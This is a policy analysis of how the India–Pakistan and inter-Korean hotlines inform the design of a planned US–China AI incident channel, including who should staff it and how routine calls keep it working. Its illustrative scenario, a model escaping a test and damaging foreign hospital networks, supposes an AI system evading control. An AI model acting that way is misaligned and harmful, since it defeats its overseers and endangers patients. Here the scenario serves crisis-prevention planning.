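# What South Asian and Korean hotlines suggest for international AI incident channels

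## The two sets of hotlines and the new AI incident channels

A hotline is a standing direct link between two governments or their armed forces, with named offices at each end. The two sides install the equipment and decide who will answer before any crisis, so that neither has to look for the right person during one. India and Pakistan have had hotlines since the early 1970s, and so have North and South Korea. The countries in each pair have gone to war with each other and remain hostile, so their hotlines offer some fifty years of evidence on how governments that distrust each other use these links and when they don't answer.

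In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a comparable link for emergencies involving artificial intelligence. An AI incident is an event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour causes or threatens serious harm and calls for an urgent response. One example would be a model that escaped from a test and began damaging hospital networks in another country. An AI incident channel is a standing link through which governments tell each other about serious AI incidents.

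The basic message on such a channel is a notification to another state that an incident has happened. A government sends it even if it does not know the cause, because engineers may need weeks to find out why a model misbehaved, and the harm could occur before they finish. The simplest reply is an acknowledgement, which confirms only that the message arrived.

### The lines between India and Pakistan

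The oldest of these lines connects the two Directors General of Military Operations (DGMOs), the generals who oversee current operations from each army's headquarters. It was set up in the aftermath of the December 1971 war. In *Resilient Nuclear Crisis Communications* (2024), Manpreet Sethi, a nuclear-policy specialist at the Centre for Air Power Studies in New Delhi, reports that the two offices exchange notes every Tuesday. The notes are mostly about activity on the Line of Control, the military line that divides Indian-held from Pakistani-held Kashmir. A scheduled contact like this, made whether or not there is anything to report, is a routine call. The DGMO line also helped the two armies reach their 2021 ceasefire on the Line of Control, which was still in force when Sethi wrote.

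The prime ministers of India and Pakistan got their own hotline in 1989. Sethi calls its use patchy. India's Atal Bihari Vajpayee used it more than once to reach Pakistan's Nawaz Sharif early in the Kargil conflict of 1999, the first crisis between the two countries after both had openly tested nuclear weapons. Much less is known about its use in later crises.

A third line connects the foreign ministries. The two governments agreed in June 2004 to create it to prevent misunderstandings and reduce the risk of accidental nuclear war, including one set off by a ballistic missile launched during an exercise. Sethi says it links the foreign ministers, but the governments' joint statement that month assigned it to the foreign secretaries, the most senior career officials in each ministry.

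The lowest-level hotlines connect local commanders who face each other across the border. They handle minor incidents on the militarised frontier, such as people crossing by accident or on purpose. After the 2005 earthquake around Muzaffarabad, the two armies opened five crossing points on the Line of Control for relief work, and local commanders used their hotlines to coordinate who moved through them.

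### The Korean lines

North and South Korea also have separate hotlines for different offices. South Korea's Yonhap news agency counted five known lines, according to *North And South Korea Restart Communication Channels* (Michigan Public, 2021), a report by NPR correspondent Anthony Kuhn. The lines connect the two countries' leaders, militaries, spy agencies and the agencies that handle inter-Korean relations.

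The civilian line is the oldest. It began in September 1971, when the two Red Cross societies opened a telephone line at Panmunjom, the truce village on the border. It grew into the liaison line, a telephone and fax link between civilian officials. The South's officials work for the Unification Ministry, which handles relations with the North. The two armies began opening military lines in 2002, when they had to coordinate road and rail work across the Demilitarized Zone. The leaders' line is the newest. Technicians connected it in April 2018, a week before Moon Jae-in and Kim Jong Un met at Panmunjom.

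In normal times, according to Michigan Public, the Korean military and civilian officials check in by phone each morning and afternoon, far more often than the Indian and Pakistani DGMOs do. The intelligence agencies' line is the least visible and may be the most durable, since it was the only one still open after North Korea cut the others in June 2020.

The UN Command, the US-led multinational force that upholds the 1953 armistice from the southern side, also has a telephone at Panmunjom that connects to the North Korean army. Its staff call it the pink phone. The South Korean government does not run this line, so it is not an inter-Korean hotline, and it gives the North a second military contact across the same border.

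### Technical, procedural and political resilience

Sethi distinguishes three qualities that a hotline needs to work. Technical resilience means that the equipment can withstand interference, deception and disruption. In practice, this requires encryption, protection against the electromagnetic pulse of a nuclear explosion, and spare capacity planned from the start. Procedural resilience means that both sides know how each will staff and operate the line. Political resilience means that the line keeps working when relations turn bad.

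Sethi judges the first two easier to build than the third, and the South Asian record supports this. India and Pakistan have gone through crises with working equipment and clear procedures, and have chosen not to use their hotlines. In the Pulwama–Balakot crisis of 2019, which began with a suicide bombing in Kashmir and led to air strikes by both countries, the Pakistani prime minister Imran Khan sent word through diplomats that he wanted to talk to his Indian counterpart, Narendra Modi, although a hotline between the prime ministers had existed for thirty years.

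The Institute for Security and Technology, the think tank that published the paper, campaigns for a new multilateral crisis-communication system called CATALINK, so it has a reason to dwell on the faults of existing lines. Sethi nevertheless finds that the military lines have worked effectively under strict protocols. A bigger problem is that the three kinds of resilience are harder to tell apart in an actual failure than on paper. When nobody calls, as apparently happened on the foreign ministries' line after India's accidental BrahMos missile launch in 2022, outsiders can rarely tell whether officials lacked a procedure or their government chose not to call. The distinction is still useful for design because the remedies differ, and better encryption, for example, won't help if a government has decided not to answer.

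### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The two governments had attempted regular talks on AI before the September 2026 agreement, holding an intergovernmental dialogue in Geneva in May 2024. According to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, officials from the National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, and the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side. Later that year, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva channel then lapsed with the change of US administration, which the Asia Society attributes mainly to how the channel was staffed. In Sethi's terms this was a political failure, and a US election was enough to cause it without any dispute between the two countries.

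Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* draws on a longer-lived precedent, the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the US and Chinese militaries discuss safety at sea. It argues that Washington and Beijing can sustain such a dialogue if they meet regularly, keep its scope narrow, and each see some practical or strategic value in attending.

The new effort began in trade talks. At a round of economic consultations in the United States the weekend before Xi's state visit of 23 to 25 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent pressed for an incident channel. ABC News' *Bessent: US proposes AI incident alert system* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes the American proposal as a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security. China's Commerce Ministry confirmed on 24 September that the two sides had held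 their first AI dialogue at that round. The Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes the ministry's spokesman as placing the dialogue under the existing economic and trade consultation mechanism. If the incident channel is placed there too, a tariff dispute that suspends the trade talks might also suspend the channel, though neither government has said where it will be placed.

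The leaders' agreement followed within two days, and each government published its own version. The White House released its version in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on 25 September. China's is item seven of eight in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The trade site ChinaTechNews printed the two passages together in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), and they differ as follows.

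| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status of the talks | The two countries "established" them | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of them |
| Subject | Risks and benefits related to SI | Risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
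| Incident channel | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

The difference in wording between the American and Chinese texts is mostly minor. "Super intelligence" is Donald Trump's preferred name for AI in general, and on that reading the two texts cover the same ground. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House announced that both sides had agreed to use the new term, yet the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. In ordinary technical use, superintelligence means a system that far exceeds human ability. An official who took the American term in that sense could conclude that a failure in an ordinary commercial model fell outside the channel. A one-line definition would remove the doubt. Neither text defines "incident" either.

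The Chinese list also includes a separate agreement for the two armed forces to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), another Associated Press report, says the Chinese statement gave few details. The summit therefore produced plans for two channels, and an accident involving a military AI system could plausibly be handled through either.

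### From September to the Shenzhen meeting

The agreement established that a channel should exist but settled very little about how it would work. The headline of Brown (2026), *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*, suggests that the American side was still preparing its proposal a week later.

Bessent gave the fullest public account of the plan on 10 November, in prepared remarks to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. He also confirmed that they had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation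 and competition* (2026), which carried the Reuters report of the speech, also noted Trump's reluctance in September to add new guardrails that might cause the United States to lose its lead.

The word "serious" goes beyond the September texts and implies a threshold, but Bessent did not say what it is. A week after the speech, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) paraphrased him as wanting either side to be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its own models. That would give the duty to warn to the country a model comes from, even if the harm first appears elsewhere.

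Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the margins of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that they agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole. Xi asked for coordination on AI safety, while Trump spoke against global rules that could constrain the technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

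The only concrete AI result on public record concerns weapons. Bessent told CNBC the next day that both leaders had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". Only the second part is limited to major actions, so the scope of even this understanding is unclear. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), which carried the Reuters account of the interview, includes no comment from Bessent on the incident channel. On 28 November, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the military understanding would work.

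It is still unclear whether the AI dialogue due in November met as a separate session, and no operating rules for the channel had become public by early December. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### What is still unpublished

The largest gap is the threshold for using the channel. Berkowitz pointed out in September that nobody outside the talks knew which incidents would justify using it or what kind of notification each side would give, and Bessent's word "serious" has clarified this only slightly. A low threshold would fill the line with reports of minor faults, and a high one would leave officials arguing during an event over whether it qualified.

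The public statements also do not say who would answer, as EconoTimes observed, or what should happen after an alert. The most visible sponsors so far have been two economic ministries, the US Treasury and China's Commerce Ministry, but the ministries that negotiated the channel will not necessarily staff it. Neither government has published how quickly the receiving side must acknowledge a message or how soon a fuller answer should follow. In Sethi's terms, these are all procedural matters, which two governments can settle on paper while relations are calm. The governments also have not announced whether the link will be a telephone, a secure text system or a list of email addresses.

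On 30 November 2026 the UK Prime Minister's Office announced that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a wider agreement, a "Manchester Compact" on AI covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The proposed compact has no text yet. Disclosure to a group of states differs from a hotline because a government could meet the commitment with a written report weeks after the event, unless the compact also set a deadline and named an office to receive urgent warnings.

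## Who should hold the line: officers, leaders or technical agencies

Who answers an AI incident channel matters because the people who can answer fastest can seldom make decisions. A duty officer can answer within seconds but cannot speak for the government. A head of government has that authority but may know little about the event, and a call to a rival leader becomes news in both countries. Engineers in a technical agency might understand what went wrong but have no say over whether the armed forces retaliate. India and Pakistan have tried lines between officers and between leaders, and the two Koreas have tried both, along with a few between technical offices.

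### Kargil, 1999

In 1999 Pakistani soldiers secretly occupied positions on the Indian side of the Line of Control near Kargil. India chose to keep using the DGMO line during the fighting that followed, and a cabinet committee knew of the decision. Sethi takes this from the memoir of General V.P. Malik, then India's army chief, who valued the calls partly for what Pakistani officers revealed. They at first feigned ignorance of the intrusion, but began to speak of defusing the situation once India started using air power. After the political leaders settled on a Pakistani withdrawal, the two offices used the line to coordinate it.

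Vajpayee used his calls to Sharif early in the conflict for a different purpose, to explain how India saw the situation and what it was doing about it. A general could have passed on the same words, but Sharif would have had to guess how far the Indian government backed them. The prime ministers, however, were in no position to work out a withdrawal unit by unit.

Malik was a participant, and other accounts are less favourable. In *25 Years of Nuclear India and Pakistan*, Sethi cites reports that the DGMO line had mixed results at Kargil, and she calls its successes over nearly fifty years "few and far between". Her 2024 judgement that the military lines have worked effectively is more positive, but it also covers the local commanders' lines, which handle simpler problems.

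### The 2019 crisis and the 2021 ceasefire

The prime ministers' line has no comparable record since Kargil. It stayed idle in the 2019 crisis, probably in part because taking a call would have looked like a concession. Khan asked for a call through diplomats, which gave Modi time to consider the request and a way to decline without leaving a direct call unanswered.

In *Pakistan* (2024), Rabia Akhtar of the University of Lahore blames a "conspicuous lack of will" on both sides to use the links they have, and argues that poor communication contributed to the greater use of force in 2019. The second claim is hard to test because governments that had already decided to strike may have avoided calls for the same reasons they struck, in which case more calls would have changed little.

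Two years later the DGMO line carried the agreement to stop firing along the Line of Control. The two offices had reached similar understandings in 2003, 2013 and 2018, but all of those broke down sooner. Scroll.in's *Indian and Pakistani armies agree to implement 2003 ceasefire*, for example, reports that in 2018 the two DGMOs promised to honour the 2003 terms "in letter and spirit". The two offices made much the same promise each time, so the line can't explain why the 2021 ceasefire lasted longer. More likely, the governments above the two generals wanted it to last. Once governments want a ceasefire, an officers' line can deliver it quickly and precisely.

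### Four days in May 2025

The most detailed evidence about the DGMO line comes from the fighting of May 2025. On 22 April, an attack at Pahalgam, in Indian-held Kashmir, killed 26 people. India blamed Pakistan-based groups and responded on 7 May with Operation Sindoor. According to *How India, Pak Arrived At A Truce* (Jacob, 2025), the operation began at 1:05 am and lasted 25 minutes, and Indian forces fired 24 missiles at nine sites that India described as terrorist camps. At 1:30 am the Indian DGMO, Lieutenant General Rajiv Ghai, called his Pakistani counterpart, Major General Kashif Abdullah, told him what India had struck and stressed that it had not targeted any Pakistani military assets.

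Ghai later said that Pakistan "brusquely turned down" the request and warned that a severe response was coming, according to the Free Press Journal's *Did attempt to communicate in immediate wake of Operation Sindoor*. Jacob describes a completed call, while Ghai spoke of an attempt to communicate, so it is unclear how much Abdullah heard before he refused. Either way, the Pakistani army had India's message within minutes of the last missile, and it still retaliated. India had attacked deliberately, and a Pakistani general had little reason to believe India's claim that the attack was limited.

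The call also drew criticism at home. The opposition politician Rahul Gandhi accused the foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, of letting the government inform Pakistan before the operation. Ghai's earlier remarks, in which he said the contact came after the strikes began, then resurfaced as a rebuttal. A government that notifies a rival of an AI incident should expect similar accusations, for instance that it told a competitor about a weakness in one of its own country's models. A public record of when each message was sent would help answer them.

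An unnamed source told Jacob that over the next three days India told foreign governments it would talk to Pakistan only through the DGMO line, and that no call came. Leaders and their advisers did speak by phone with other capitals. India's national security adviser, Ajit Doval, spoke to the US Secretary of State, Marco Rubio. On the night of 9 May, according to an official statement carried by the Consulate General of India, San Francisco, Vice President JD Vance called Modi to warn that Pakistan might launch a major attack. A foreign leader could therefore reach Modi within hours, and the lack of contact between him and his Pakistani counterpart was a choice.

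### The call of 10 May

Early on 10 May India hit Pakistani air bases, and Pakistan launched its own operation. Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs called this operation self-defence under the UN Charter in its *Transcript of the weekly media briefing by the spokesperson* (2025). Pakistan then asked for a call between the DGMOs, and Indian officials have described the request in two ways. NDTV's *'Received A Message From Pak'* reports that Ghai told reporters on 11 May that Abdullah had sent him a hotline message that morning, asking whether he was willing to talk. Two days later, foreign ministry spokesman Randhir Jaiswal said the request came to his ministry from Pakistan's High Commission, its embassy in New Delhi, at 12:37 pm.

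The generals spoke at 3:35 pm. By Ghai's account in IANS's *Pakistan proposed military pause, reveals India*, Abdullah proposed an end to hostilities. The halt took effect at 5 pm. Once the right two people were talking, they stopped a conflict between two nuclear powers in less than ninety minutes, about half the time it had taken to get them on the phone.

The two descriptions of the request may both be true, because Pakistan could have sent a hotline message and followed it up through its diplomats. A fault on the line would also explain why Pakistan went through diplomats. The Federal's summary of Jaiswal's briefing, *‘Indus treaty in abeyance until…’*, gives no reason, so it doesn't settle whether Pakistan had trouble connecting.

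At least part of the wait was probably deliberate. The equipment is built for speed. Singh (2025) describes a phone in New Delhi's South Block that a major or lieutenant colonel always attends. When he lifts the receiver, a phone rings 700 kilometres away in the Pakistani army headquarters in Rawalpindi, and a duty officer answers. But the duty officers don't negotiate, and Ghai said "it was decided" that he would speak to Abdullah, without saying who decided. After he retired, General Anil Chauhan, India's chief of defence staff during the conflict, said India was determined to achieve its military objectives before it considered a ceasefire, and had already planned more waves of strikes (Hindustan Times, *'Pakistan asked for ceasefire, we kept them waiting'*, 2026). He also said a principle of the operation was that India should deliver the last strike in any escalation (Hindustan Times,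 *'Once the Pakistanis picked up the phone…'*, 2026).

Operators of an AI channel should measure how long it takes to reach someone with authority, because a duty officer may answer quickly but be unable to make decisions. A three-hour wait was tolerable for a ceasefire, despite whatever damage the strikes did in the meantime. It could be far too long if a malfunctioning model were spreading between hospital networks. However, a government whose own hospitals were failing would have no military reason to keep the caller waiting, as one in an armed conflict might.

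India also had a political reason to prefer the officers' line. Dawn reported that the Indian government insisted the two countries had worked out the halt directly and that the Pakistani DGMO had initiated the call. Rubio, however, had announced that the two would start talks on a broad set of issues at a neutral site. Donald Trump has repeatedly taken credit for the ceasefire, and in Hindustan Times' *‘It didn’t leak from us’* (2026), Chauhan hinted that Pakistan had leaked its details to Washington. A call between generals let New Delhi treat the halt as a military arrangement that implied no wider negotiation, which would have been much harder if the prime ministers had made the call.

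The generals stayed in contact afterwards. India used the hotline on 11 May to protest at violations of the understanding (The Week, *Hotline message sent to Pak DGMO highlighting violation of May 10 understanding*, 2025). The DGMOs had planned to speak again at noon on 12 May but spoke at about 5 pm (IANS, *India, Pakistan DGMOs talk on hotline for border calmness restoration*). Nearly all the detail about these days comes from Indian officials, who had an incentive to show Pakistan asking first, so the times of the calls are more reliable than the explanations given for them.

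### Did anyone use the Korean leaders' line?

Staff tested the Korean leaders' line with a call of 4 minutes and 19 seconds when it opened in April 2018 (DW, *North and South Korea open historic hotline*, 2018). Moon Jae-in and Kim Jong Un had still not used it by 13 May, more than two weeks after their first summit, though an official in Moon's office said they would "sooner or later" (Park, *Moon, Kim to talk over inter-Korean hotline 'soon'*, 2018).

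The leaders of North and South Korea probably never used their hotline. Reuters' *What we know about inter-Korean hotlines, unique symbol for testy ties* reports that officials in Seoul said in 2019 that the line had never been used. In the memoir of John Bolton, Trump's former national security adviser, Moon also says that Kim had never used it, according to Watching America's *John Bolton’s Shots at President Moon*. The Korea Times' *Cheong Wa Dae says much of Bolton's memoir on Korea 'distorted'* (2020) reports that Moon's office dismissed much of Bolton's account of the summit diplomacy as "distorted". His account is therefore weak evidence on its own, but on this point it agrees with the officials in Seoul.

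*Hotlines between Two Koreas* (Boo and Moon, 2021) makes the contrary claim that the line was "effectively used" to arrange the leaders' surprise second meeting on 26 May 2018. Chung-in Moon was a special adviser to the South Korean president at the time, so he may have known things others did not. But the paper is careless about this line, dating its installation to 2018 in one passage and 2020 in another. Aides could also have used the phones to arrange the meeting without either leader speaking, and officials in Seoul might not have counted that as use.

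Even the location of the North Korean phone is uncertain. Park places it on Kim's desk, Boo and Moon place it in the headquarters of the ruling Workers' Party, and DW reports that the test call went to the State Affairs Commission. The location matters because a leader who works in another building cannot answer quickly, whatever the agreement calls the line.

The two leaders had less need of their own phone line because their intelligence agencies already had one. Neither government has officially acknowledged the line, which connects South Korea's National Intelligence Service with the Workers' Party's United Front Department. The agencies set it up after the first summit in 2000. Boo and Moon describe it as a quasi-hotline between the leaders. Officials used it to arrange a visit to Seoul by Kim's envoy Kim Yong-chol in February 2018 and a trip to Pyongyang by two South Korean envoys.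 The people on the line had access to the leaders and could explore an idea without publicly committing the leaders to it. This arrangement may be a better model for the top level of an AI channel than a direct phone line between leaders.

An earlier Korean episode shows what a message from a country's leaders can add. On 29 June 2002 a North Korean patrol boat attacked a South Korean naval vessel, killing six sailors. The North quickly sent a hotline message saying that nobody had planned the clash, that local personnel were solely responsible, and that it regretted the incident. Boo and Moon, who take the text from the memoir of former intelligence chief Lim Dong-won, credit the message with helping to keep the battle from escalating. The inter-Korean military lines did not open until that September, so the message must have gone over another link. An officer in the fleet that had just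 opened fire could hardly have given the same assurance, because the South needed to know what the North's leaders had intended.

### The case for civilian hosts

Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, recommend that civilian agencies on both sides hold the AI channel. Their paper, *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, dates from after Trump's visit to Beijing earlier in 2026 but before the September agreement, and they call its recommendations provisional.

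The proposed channel would be voluntary, link only the United States and China, and carry no enforceable commitments. The two governments would use it to share technical facts about common dangers: malfunctions, loss of control, theft of models by third parties, misuse by non-state groups, and unintended cross-border effects. They would use other channels for disputes over blame, exchanges of intelligence and attacks by one state on the other. They would formally recognise the channel, provide for its renewal and keep it working through regular non-emergency exchanges. They could widen its scope or admit other countries later.

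On the American side, the State Department would lead, with support from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main contact with companies that build advanced models. The State Department already hosts the American end of the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, which exchanges arms-control notifications. A State Department official directs that centre, with a serving military officer as deputy. Elmgren and Koh suggest copying this arrangement, with someone from CAISI as deputy.

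For China, Elmgren and Koh pair the foreign ministry with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the lead AI regulator, which oversees security assessments of models before release. The foreign ministry is the State Department's natural counterpart but lacks technical expertise. The CAC has that expertise and is close to the political leadership, so it could pass a message to specialists without first sending it up the political chain. Elmgren and Koh also consider letting the CAC lead. It has both a Communist Party identity and a state identity, and they recommend that it take part under its state identity.

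This plan includes neither the US Treasury nor China's Commerce Ministry, the channel's most visible sponsors since September. But Elmgren and Koh present their pairing as one option among several and say the choice should depend on how the wider AI dialogue develops.

Elmgren and Koh base much of their argument on the defects of existing US-China links. A call on the Defense Telephone Link, which connects the two defence establishments, requires 48 hours' notice. The people who answer the current lines lack the expertise to judge what an AI failure means. China also did not use the defence link during House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022 or the balloon incident of 2023. Elmgren and Koh conclude that military institutions "may be especially sensitive" to political shocks, though they concede that no US-China channel is immune.

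The first two defects are strong reasons to build something new, but the third is a weaker reason to keep the military out, because some of the examples offered for it concern a different line. The unanswered calls after the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and the 2001 Hainan air collision were made on the Beijing–Washington hotline, which serves the two countries' leaders. These examples suggest that Beijing has treated a political line much as it has treated a military one.

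Some Chinese military lines do carry routine warnings. Boo and Moon describe a direct telephone link between a South Korean air-defence control centre and China's Northern Theater Command. In October 2019 China used such contact to tell South Korea the route and purpose of a flight before its aircraft entered South Korea's air defence identification zone, where Seoul monitors approaching planes. This is only one flight, but the message was similar in form to an AI notification because it was short, factual and sent before South Korea had to guess what the aircraft were doing.

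### How the proposal fares against the two records

Evidence from South Asia conflicts with the IAPS recommendation. The armies have kept their hotline through several crises and used it to end one of them. The prime ministers' hotline has fallen out of use, and Akhtar calls the foreign ministries' line "near-defunct".

Military discipline may explain some of the difference, but the armies also have more to talk about. They face each other along a disputed line where shooting, straying and crossing happen all the time, so they have something to discuss every week. The foreign ministries' hotline was meant for rare emergencies. An AI channel in civilian hands would also have little to discuss regularly unless the two agencies found something useful to exchange between incidents.

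Pakistan's politics also limits the comparison. Akhtar refers to the country's "all-powerful army and spy chiefs", and expects them to phone India's national security adviser and the US defence secretary if fighting spread across the border. She thinks escalation on that scale would work against the use of both the DGMO and the foreign ministries' lines. Because the army has this power, an Indian general who phones Rawalpindi is calling the institution that makes many of Pakistan's security decisions. A US officer who phoned a Chinese counterpart about a fault in a commercial model would not have that advantage, since neither country's armed forces regulate the companies that build such models.

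In Korea, a line's civilian status did not protect it from being cut. The Asia Business Daily's *Six Cases of Inter-Korean Direct Phone Line Disconnection* reports that on 9 June 2020 North Korea announced it would cut all links with the South, including the leaders' line, and that it answered neither the liaison office nor the military line that morning. The two leaders exchanged letters before the lines were restored in 2021. When a single authority controls every line, which agency answers makes little difference to whether the line is cut.

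The few lines that stayed open in 2020 are more informative than the ones that closed. The UN Command's line to the North Korean army stayed open, so a military link outlasted civilian ones, though the North had earlier cut it for five years from 2013. Another line connected the air traffic controllers at Incheon and Pyongyang. Controllers use it only for aircraft that pass through the airspace Pyongyang manages, and Boo and Moon consider it too narrow to count as communication with the North. That narrowness is attractive for an AI channel. The controllers had a continuing job and no authority to discuss anything else, so cutting them off would have disrupted flights without putting much pressure on Seoul.

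A technical purpose did not protect every line, though. In 2005 the two Koreas opened a line between their maritime authorities, who used it to issue ship permits and pass on news of emergency patients. It closed after May 2010, when South Korea barred North Korean ships from its waters in response to the sinking of the South Korean warship Cheonan. The ban removed most of the business that had justified the line. US-China technical exchanges on AI could suffer in the same way if export controls or security rules prevented the two countries' agencies from discussing the models involved.

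The two records give little support to the idea that civilian hosts make a line harder to disrupt. The better argument for the IAPS pairing is that CAISI and the CAC would understand the messages and have working relationships with the companies whose engineers could stop the damage.

### What each level would add in an AI incident

Technical staff would be most useful in the first hours. Suppose a model escapes from an American test and starts damaging hospital networks in China. CAISI could ask the developer which model it was, what access it had, how to recognise its traffic and how to block it. Chinese hospitals could act on that information before anyone had established the cause. An officer or a president could pass it on, but would first have to get it from the same technical staff.

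Officers would matter because the same traffic might look like an attack. Chinese military cyber units could see it before civilian agencies had explained it, and prepare to respond in kind. An American officer could tell a Chinese counterpart that US forces were not conducting an operation against those hospitals. The other side might not accept the statement, as in May 2025, but it would reach the people considering a military response. A message to the CAC might not reach them in time.

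Leaders would get involved when the incident had killed people, when the other side rejected the technical explanation, or when stopping the damage required an action no agency could order. A president can state the government's intentions and offer help or restraint on its behalf. But the Indian and Korean experience suggests a plan should not depend on two leaders being willing to speak.

| | Technical agencies | Officers | Leaders |
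|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge in the first hours | Which model is involved, how it behaves, how to contain it | Whether their own forces are conducting an operation | Little until staff brief them |
| What they may decide | What technical data to share; what to ask of the developer | How to carry out restraint that superiors have approved | Whether to retaliate, apologise or offer help |
| How fast a caller can reach them | Depends on night and weekend staffing | Seconds for a duty officer; about three hours for the DGMO in May 2025 | Hours if willing; indefinitely long if not |
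| Political cost of a call | Probably low, until the incident becomes public | Moderate; lower than a leaders' call | High |

The best arrangement is probably a civilian technical desk with an officer on duty at all hours and standing permission to send a first notification without political approval. The same message should go to a named military office on each side, and the two governments should agree in advance which events require the desk to wake someone senior. The military crisis-communication memorandum that the two governments promised in September could provide the military contact. Without standing permission, a technical desk would have the same problem as the South Block telephone, where an officer is always present but someone else has to decide whether the general may talk.

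The proposed partners also differ in power. The CAC issues regulations and can order Chinese companies to act, whereas CAISI works with American developers largely through agreements. If a Chinese official asked for a model to be switched off, CAISI might have to persuade the developer or find another agency that could compel it. The Chinese side could easily read the resulting delay as unwillingness, so the operating rules should state what each desk can order and what it can only request.

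Having several offices on one side also makes contradictory messages more likely. Days after one request arrived, India's army and foreign ministry gave different accounts of how it had reached them. In an AI incident, a discrepancy like that could make a truthful warning look like a cover story. If every notification had a number and a time, and the technical desk kept the only official log, both governments could check that the officers and the engineers were describing the same event.

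## Regular calls and what they keep working

A line between the right offices can still fail during an incident. India and Pakistan, and the two Koreas, have relied on routine calls to keep their lines working, on very different schedules.

### Who called when

The Indian and Pakistani DGMO offices began their weekly calls after two crises in which nobody used the line. Davinder Singh's *Hotline Communication* (2014) identifies these as a regional crisis in 1987 and another over Kashmir in the spring of 1990. The two countries then agreed in December 1990 to use the line every week, "if only to exchange routine information". Kanwal gives the same sequence as Singh, who is a retired brigadier from the Indian army's Corps of Signals. The call takes place at 10 a.m. on Tuesdays, according to Open Magazine's *The All-Weather Hotline*.

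General Malik writes in his memoir, which Open Magazine quotes, that the Tuesday calls continued through the Kargil conflict and moved to the next day when either country had a public holiday. Singh describes hotline use during the conflict as sporadic at best. Both accounts could be right if the offices made their weekly call and few others.

On the weekly call, the two sides exchange notes on frontier activity and complain about each other's firing. The two generals need not take part. NDTV reports one exchange between brigadier-level officers, after which an Indian army spokesman called the talks routine and stressed that the DGMOs had not spoken. The call therefore tests the telephone and the staff around it, but not how quickly either side can bring a general to the phone, which was the slow step in May 2025.

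When their lines were open, the Korean armies spoke twice a day. The calls were at 9 a.m. and 4 p.m., according to *Inter-Korean Military Communications Cut Off Again After 2 Years* by Yang Nak-gyu, a military reporter at the Asia Business Daily. Most of them only confirmed that the other side was there. The South also used the west coast line to send the North formal notices, and the armies made unscheduled calls whenever they needed to, according to the *2020 Defence White Paper* (2020) from South Korea's Ministry of National Defense.

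Asia Economy's *Ministry of Unification* reports that civilian officials on the liaison line made an opening call at 9 a.m. and a closing call at 5 p.m., even when they had nothing to discuss. They worked only on weekdays, while the armies also called on weekends, according to Samaj Weekly. *Hotline Between Two Koreas* (Moon and Boo, 2020) reports that the UN Command tested its line to the North Korean army once a day.

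The simplest routine was between North and South Korean patrol ships in the Yellow Sea (the West Sea to Koreans). In June 2004 the two militaries agreed to share a radio frequency, along with a set of flag and light signals for use if the radio failed. Radio Free Asia's *North, South Korean Navies Talk by Radio* (2004) describes an early exchange in which a South Korean sailor raised a flag to signal that his ship had no hostile intent, and a North Korean sailor raised another to show that he had understood.

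The radio check later took a fixed form, which Yang describes in *North and South Korea Without Communication... Is Military Talks Possible?* At 9 a.m. the South Korean ship radioed "Hallasan" on channel 12 of the international maritime band, and the North Korean ship answered "Baekdusan", both names of famous mountains. The reply only acknowledged the call, and a sailor could give it without consulting anyone.

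### Everyday business on the South Asian lines

Officers on the South Asian frontier had plenty to discuss. Singh notes that after the 2005 earthquake, relief workers could not reach some areas from the Pakistani side. Local commanders therefore coordinated crossings by hotline and had to let through people their armies would normally have treated as a threat.

In October 2011 an Indian army helicopter strayed across the Line of Control in bad weather and landed at Skardu. The DGMOs discussed it on their line while India's foreign ministry approached Pakistan separately, and Pakistan let the helicopter fly home with everyone aboard. The two offices had used the line earlier, after Kargil, to exchange information about prisoners and the burial of the dead.

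A smaller case shows how the local lines worked. In August 2014 a motorboat carrying Satyasheel Yadav of India's Border Security Force broke down on the Chenab river, and the current swept it to the Pakistani bank. Sethi calls Yadav an officer, but The Hindu describes him as a jawan, an ordinary soldier. Local commanders used their hotlines to make contact and trace him, with support from diplomats. Joint teams examined Yadav medically at a border meeting, and Pakistan then returned him and the boat. The Express Tribune's *Pakistan hands back BSF soldier to India* (2014) reports that he was in custody for 48 hours.

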